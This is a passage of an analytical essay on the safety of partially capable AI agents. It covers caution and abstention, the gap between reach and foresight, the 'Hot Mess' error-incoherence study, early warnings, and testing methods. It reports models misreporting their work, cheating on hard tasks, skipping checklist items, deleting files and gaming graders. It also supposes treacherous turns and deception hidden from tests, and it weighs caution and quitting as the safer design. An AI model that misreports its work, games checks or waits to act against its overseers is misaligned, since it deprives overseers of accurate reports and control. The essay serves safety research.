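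Plaut describes a 2026 theorem by Liaw and Plaut for agents that cannot ask for help. The agent either acts or abstains, and it gradually acts in a wider range of unfamiliar situations. The theorem assumes that abstaining always has a value of zero. It also assumes that each situation is independent of the last, so it does not cover agents whose actions affect the situations they face later.

Asking for help relies on the mentor answering every question before the agent has to act. A low average rate of questions doesn't guarantee this, because one change can make many systems ask at once, as when Waymo's requests for confirmation piled up during the blackout. Plaut accepts that supervision may become impractical if there are too many agents per supervisor, and recommends that an agent do nothing or follow a fallback policy until help arrives, which again requires finding a safe way to wait.

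### What caution costs

Recent tests suggest that some caution can make AI agents safer with little loss of helpfulness. Plaut reports an experiment in which researchers told language model agents that they could quit a task. The researchers tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, and another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Just mentioning the option raised average safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. Telling the agents to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences, or if they needed more information, raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI gained 0.64 in safety, although some of them lost more helpfulness.

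The experiment had no comparison group that received a general reminder about safety, so the option to quit may not have caused all of the improvement. The scoring also treated quitting as the end of the task, but an agent that quits a real job may leave someone else to finish or undo the work.

Penalizing uncertainty can hurt performance. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO, which uses such a penalty, often fails to reach expert performance even when the training data include an expert's runs. Stronger pessimism has done worse. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

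Caution reduces a system's usefulness least when its work is mostly familiar and the dangerous steps are few and easy to recognise. An agent redesigning a payments network, by contrast, has reason to be uncertain at nearly every step. If it stopped or asked each time, its operators would have to do much of the work themselves, and they would be tempted to make it less cautious. Plaut argues that companies should not deploy agents for high-stakes work unless they can at least partly supervise them, but expects commercial pressure to push some companies to do so anyway.

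## What this implies about partially capable systems

To change the world safely, a system needs both *reach*, which is how large a change it can cause, and *foresight*, which is how large a change it can make and still predict the results. A system with little reach does little harm even if it predicts badly. A system that foresaw the results of everything it did would not have accidents from unexpected results, though it might still have bad goals. The danger is greatest for a partially capable system, whose reach exceeds its foresight.

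### Why reach can outrun foresight

Suppose a system with foresight f mispredicts a change of size s with probability s/(s + f), so it is wrong half the time about changes of size f. Suppose also that each wrong prediction does harm equal to the size of the change. If the system makes a change as large as its reach R, the expected harm is R²/(R + f).

| Reach | Foresight | Chance of a wrong prediction | Expected harm |
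|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 9.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 190 | 5% | 0.5 |

The formula is only an illustration, but whenever the chance of a wrong prediction depends on the ratio of reach to foresight, foresight has to grow faster than reach to keep expected harm constant. If both grow tenfold, the chance of a wrong prediction stays the same, but expected harm grows tenfold.

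A system's reach can also grow without any change to the system itself. Within minutes, a company can give an agent the password to a live database or run a thousand copies of the agent. Foresight about slow consequences can't be added as quickly, because someone has to wait for those consequences to happen.

Current models' abilities are uneven enough to make such a gap plausible. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested it and five other models on tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by its standard for employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

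In an earlier round, a model misread a condition it had created. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, the units of text that models read and write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The mistake did no damage, but a system that acted on its own findings might have discarded good models because of it.

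The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. Epoch dropped one charting task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model with the best mathematics score trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat a paid professional on 15.8% of a set of real freelance projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test came out. These tests measure the quality of finished work, not foresight, so they show only that a model can be very good at one kind of task and unreliable at another.

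### Failures that look like industrial accidents

If reach outruns foresight, AI failures may resemble industrial accidents, in which nobody intends the harm and one accident differs from the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for signs of this by having models attempt the same task many times. They split a model's error into a consistent part and an inconsistent part:

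error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its individual results differ from that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*.

Suppose a coding agent's repair has to pass four tests and always passes three. If it fails the same test every time, all the error is bias, and error-incoherence is 0%. If it fails a random test each time, it passes each test 75% of the time. Averaged over the tests, bias² is then 0.25² = 0.0625 and variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so error-incoherence is 75%. The total error is 0.25 in both cases.

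Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software issues from SWE-bench, and questions about the models' attitudes to safety. When asked one question about disconnection repeatedly, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time.

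In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain much of this but not all of it, because longer attempts at the same question also had clearly higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although they were about as accurate. This doesn't show that length causes the inconsistency, since a model that has already gone wrong may take longer to finish.

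Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, but the trend was noisy.

In one artificial experiment, transformers were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They saw only positions the program had reached during training, but in the test they continued from positions they had reached themselves, which directly created self-caused shift. Error-incoherence rose with every step until some of the smaller models stalled. Larger transformers had much less bias but only somewhat less variance, so increasing their size helped them find the right direction more than it helped them follow it consistently.

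Averaging several answers to a question reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is impractical for a system acting in the world, because it usually can't return to the starting state and try again. Inconsistent failures are also hard to find before deployment. If a harmful error occurs in one run in 1,000, a tester who watches 100 runs has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, but a million runs after deployment would produce about 1,000 such errors.

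Critics accept the measurements more readily than the conclusion. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, so it doesn't show how large the errors are. By this measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. The ratio can also mislead about systematic danger. A model with a total error of 100, 90% of it from variance, has more error from bias (10) than a model with a total error of 4, all of it from bias. The post adds that the paper largely assumes away AI that deceives people in pursuit of hidden goals. Such a system could answer test questions well, so its plans would not show up in either bias or variance.

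A commenter on *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* asks how models could be getting less coherent while companies compete to keep them coherent on longer tasks. Replying to a similar objection, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the Hot Mess paper's senior author, says that companies work hard to reduce total error but not to change how it divides into bias and variance. Total error can fall while the share that comes from variance, or inconsistency, rises. If bias² falls from 5 to 1 and variance from 5 to 2, total error falls from 10 to 3, but variance's share of it rises from 50% to 67%.

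*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the paper's experiments are also consistent with other conclusions. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the paper's single measure, error-incoherence, combines failures with different causes and remedies. For example, an agent that forgets which folder it is in and one that wavers between two plausible repairs could both score high on this measure, but checking the disk would help only the first.

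A wrong world model can produce the same error every time, even when the system has the right goal. This is a further problem for the paper, which treats bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal. On the Wall task, the planner had the right goal but kept choosing actions that were too large. The Cruise car might well have pulled over again after an identical crash. Accidents caused by poor foresight can therefore fall into either the bias or the variance part of the error.

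Hägele and colleagues worry that bias would dominate if developers trained capable models on a badly specified goal. The models they studied also date from 2025. The evidence gives reason to expect many erratic failures on long tasks, but it is little help in estimating how likely a capable system is to pursue a bad goal.

### Would an early failure serve as a warning?

Partial ability might also limit the danger. A system attempting lasting harm has to predict how people will respond, and if it can't, the attempt will probably fail in public while people still have time to react. Sam Marks, Christiano and Carlsmith have made related arguments about catching bad behaviour early.

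Suppose a harmful plan works only if a system gets 20 separate predictions right, and that it can try again after each failure.

| Accuracy per prediction | Chance that the plan works | Average failures before the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7.2 |
| 95% | 36% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |

People would probably get several warnings at 90% accuracy but none at 99%. The hope of getting warnings therefore depends on systems spending enough time able to attempt something noticeable, but not to do great damage, while they are still clumsy.

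A failed attempt can also do permanent harm. The 20 predictions determine whether the system reaches its goal, but the first step alone may do the damage. A system might disable a hospital network to keep people from interfering with its plan, then fail at everything else, and patients would still be in danger. Accidents can also do permanent harm without any harmful plan, because the loss itself may be the first visible sign of a mistake.

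A system that recognises its limits might wait to act until it is more capable. This is a treacherous turn in which the system delays because it knows its foresight is poor. Waiting requires the system to judge its own chances well, and a system with a faulty world model may misjudge those too. Most warnings would therefore come from overconfident systems, with few from well-calibrated ones that have bad goals. Observers couldn't tell from an absence of incidents alone whether systems are safe or the dangerous ones are waiting.

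People may also respond to a warning by repairing only the fault they saw. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives a small-scale example. Claude Opus 4.5 often stopped before finishing large tasks, so the author gave it a checklist to complete before it could exit. The model went through only part of the checklist, or listed problems as future work instead of fixing them. The author patched these loopholes one by one. The final setup mostly worked, but made the work slower and more bloated.

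According to the post, the behaviour it describes has a 70% chance of being greatly reduced within a year on similar tasks, but is very likely to persist where even experts struggle to check the work. Companies have more commercial reason to fix faults that customers notice than faults they don't. Deployed systems offer some support for this worry. Waymo's update after the San Francisco blackout, for example, addresses only regional power failures. Users reported that Claude Code destroyed files through a misread tilde in November 2025 and through misread links in September 2026. Two reports can't show whether such losses became rarer in between, but fixing the first fault would not have prevented the second.

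Warnings are still valuable, and they are most likely when a system fails by accident, because it has no reason to hide the failure. They are least reliable for deliberate harm, which is what the hopeful argument is meant to address.

### When a system damages what it depends on

AI systems need electricity, chips, networks and people to maintain them, so a system that valued its survival would have a reason to protect these things. But as with Ngo's objection to Christiano's cascade, a reason to avoid a catastrophe helps only if the system can foresee it. A partially capable system could mistakenly destroy what it depends on. If people depend on the same things, the system would stop working too late to protect them.

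The strongest case for this possibility is that a system is likely to know least about conditions that never changed during training, and that stocks and spare capacity can hide the damage when those conditions are disrupted. Training provides little direct evidence of what would happen without them. A system may have read about supply failures and still not know which supplier its own data centre can't do without. Suppose an agent that buys parts for a power station stops ordering one it rarely needs. The station has enough for 18 months, and until the stock runs out, the agent's records will show only lower costs. But the only supplier closes after six months, and starting production elsewhere takes two years. Even if someone notices on the day the supplier closes and acts at once, the station will be without the part for a year.

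Smaller versions of this failure have already occurred. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash helped use up the buying demand it depended on, and Claude Code's script deleted Git data that could have restored other files. Models can also degrade the training data of their successors.

These cases also show why such damage often stays limited. An exchange could halt trading, and people kept supplying new examples of their own. Sometimes a system's failure protects people. The Cruise car's slipping wheel triggered a fault mode that cut the dragging short, although too late to prevent severe injuries.

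A system's dependence on resources such as computing and power therefore protects people only if its mistakes stop it before they harm anyone else. An agent that uses up its own computing budget stops without affecting other people. But if its mistakes bring down a regional power grid, it may stop at the same time as the hospitals, or later if its data centre has better backup generators than they do.

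None of the known cases comes close to a system destroying the infrastructure of a whole society. That would require a system with great reach and poor foresight, and a society with few independent backups. The argument is a good reason not to count on an AI's self-interest as a safeguard. It doesn't show that such a collapse is likely, and people can make one less likely by keeping essential supplies and repair skills outside the control of any one system.

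### Telling inability from bad aims

A system that causes harm may have failed to foresee it or may not have been trying to avoid it. *The Hot Mess of AI* can't settle which, because either kind of failure can be consistent or erratic. Redwood Research's post shows that the two are hard to tell apart even when a person can question the system afterwards.

The author reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems and cheated on very hard tasks. In one case, a model ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the job was done, even though the script had printed errors showing that it had failed. When the author later asked about the computers, the model said that the script had failed. In another case, a model wrote questions that were supposed to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions contained the answer to one of the steps.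 When asked for examples, the model presented some without mentioning this flaw, but it identified the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

Ignorance doesn't explain the first case well, since the model had seen the errors. The second case is less clear, because the model could recognise the flaw but may not have looked for it until someone asked. Redwood Research is uncertain how far such cases reflect the models' drives and how far they reflect limited ability. It suspects that training rewarded models for appearing to succeed on tasks that are hard to grade, and it describes the result as a collection of habits rather than deliberate sabotage. Mowshowitz similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

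The post is based mainly on its author's experience with models that have since been replaced. The author also gave them unusually hard tasks and left them unsupervised for long periods, which probably made the problems more common.

A better test is to change one thing and run the agent again from the same point. If the agent receives the missing fact and acts differently, ignorance was probably the cause. If it already had the fact but behaves better only when it expects someone to check, its aims or habits are more likely the cause. Google's coding agent, for example, would presumably have created the folder if it had been told that the folder was missing. An agent's own explanation of why it acted is weaker evidence. Redwood Research doubts that Claude Opus 4.5 could report its own motives much better than another AI reading the same record.

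The two failures can also make each other worse. When one agent exaggerates its progress, the next agent reads its write-up and starts with a false picture of the project, so it can fail even if it is honest and competent. Redwood Research found that models sometimes got something important wrong, apparently because another model's output had misled them. Reviewers also tended to believe the write-ups unless their instructions specified what kind of cheating to look for.

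### Testing systems in the states their actions create

An ordinary test starts an AI system in a clean state that the testers prepared. To measure the failure discussed here, testers also need to start the system from states it produced itself, especially after a mistake. They can let an agent work in an isolated copy of a real environment, save the state after each step, and restart the agent many times from the states that followed an error.

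Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 2% of runs and then makes the damage worse in 30% of those. A tester who watches 500 runs will see about ten serious errors and about three cases of further damage. If the tester saves the state after each of the ten errors and restarts the agent 50 times from each state, that gives 500 trials of what the agent does after an error. These trials are less informative than 500 separate errors because they share ten starting points, but far more informative than three cases. Restarting also shows whether the agent makes the damage worse every time from a given state or only occasionally.

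Testers would have to collect new states after each update, since a changed policy makes different mistakes. They should also make the tasks harder as models improve. Redwood Research notes that bad behaviour is most common near the limit of what a model can do, so the behaviour can seem to be disappearing on a fixed set of tasks when it still occurs on harder ones. Testers should also examine the disk, the database or the finished product, not just the agent's account of it. The script that failed to set up the computers produced visible errors, but the agent left them out of its report.

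An agent's ability to predict the effects of its actions needs to be tested separately from its other abilities. Before each large action, the agent could write down what it expects to change, and a separate program could compare the prediction with what actually changed. An operator could let the agent make larger changes only after its predictions about smaller ones have proved accurate.

This method works best for changes that an isolated copy can reproduce. A copy of a company's software contains no customers or competitors, so testing predictions about them requires small real-world trials and time for the results to appear. A trial that raises prices for 1% of customers can show how many of them leave within a year, but not how competitors would respond if prices rose for everyone.
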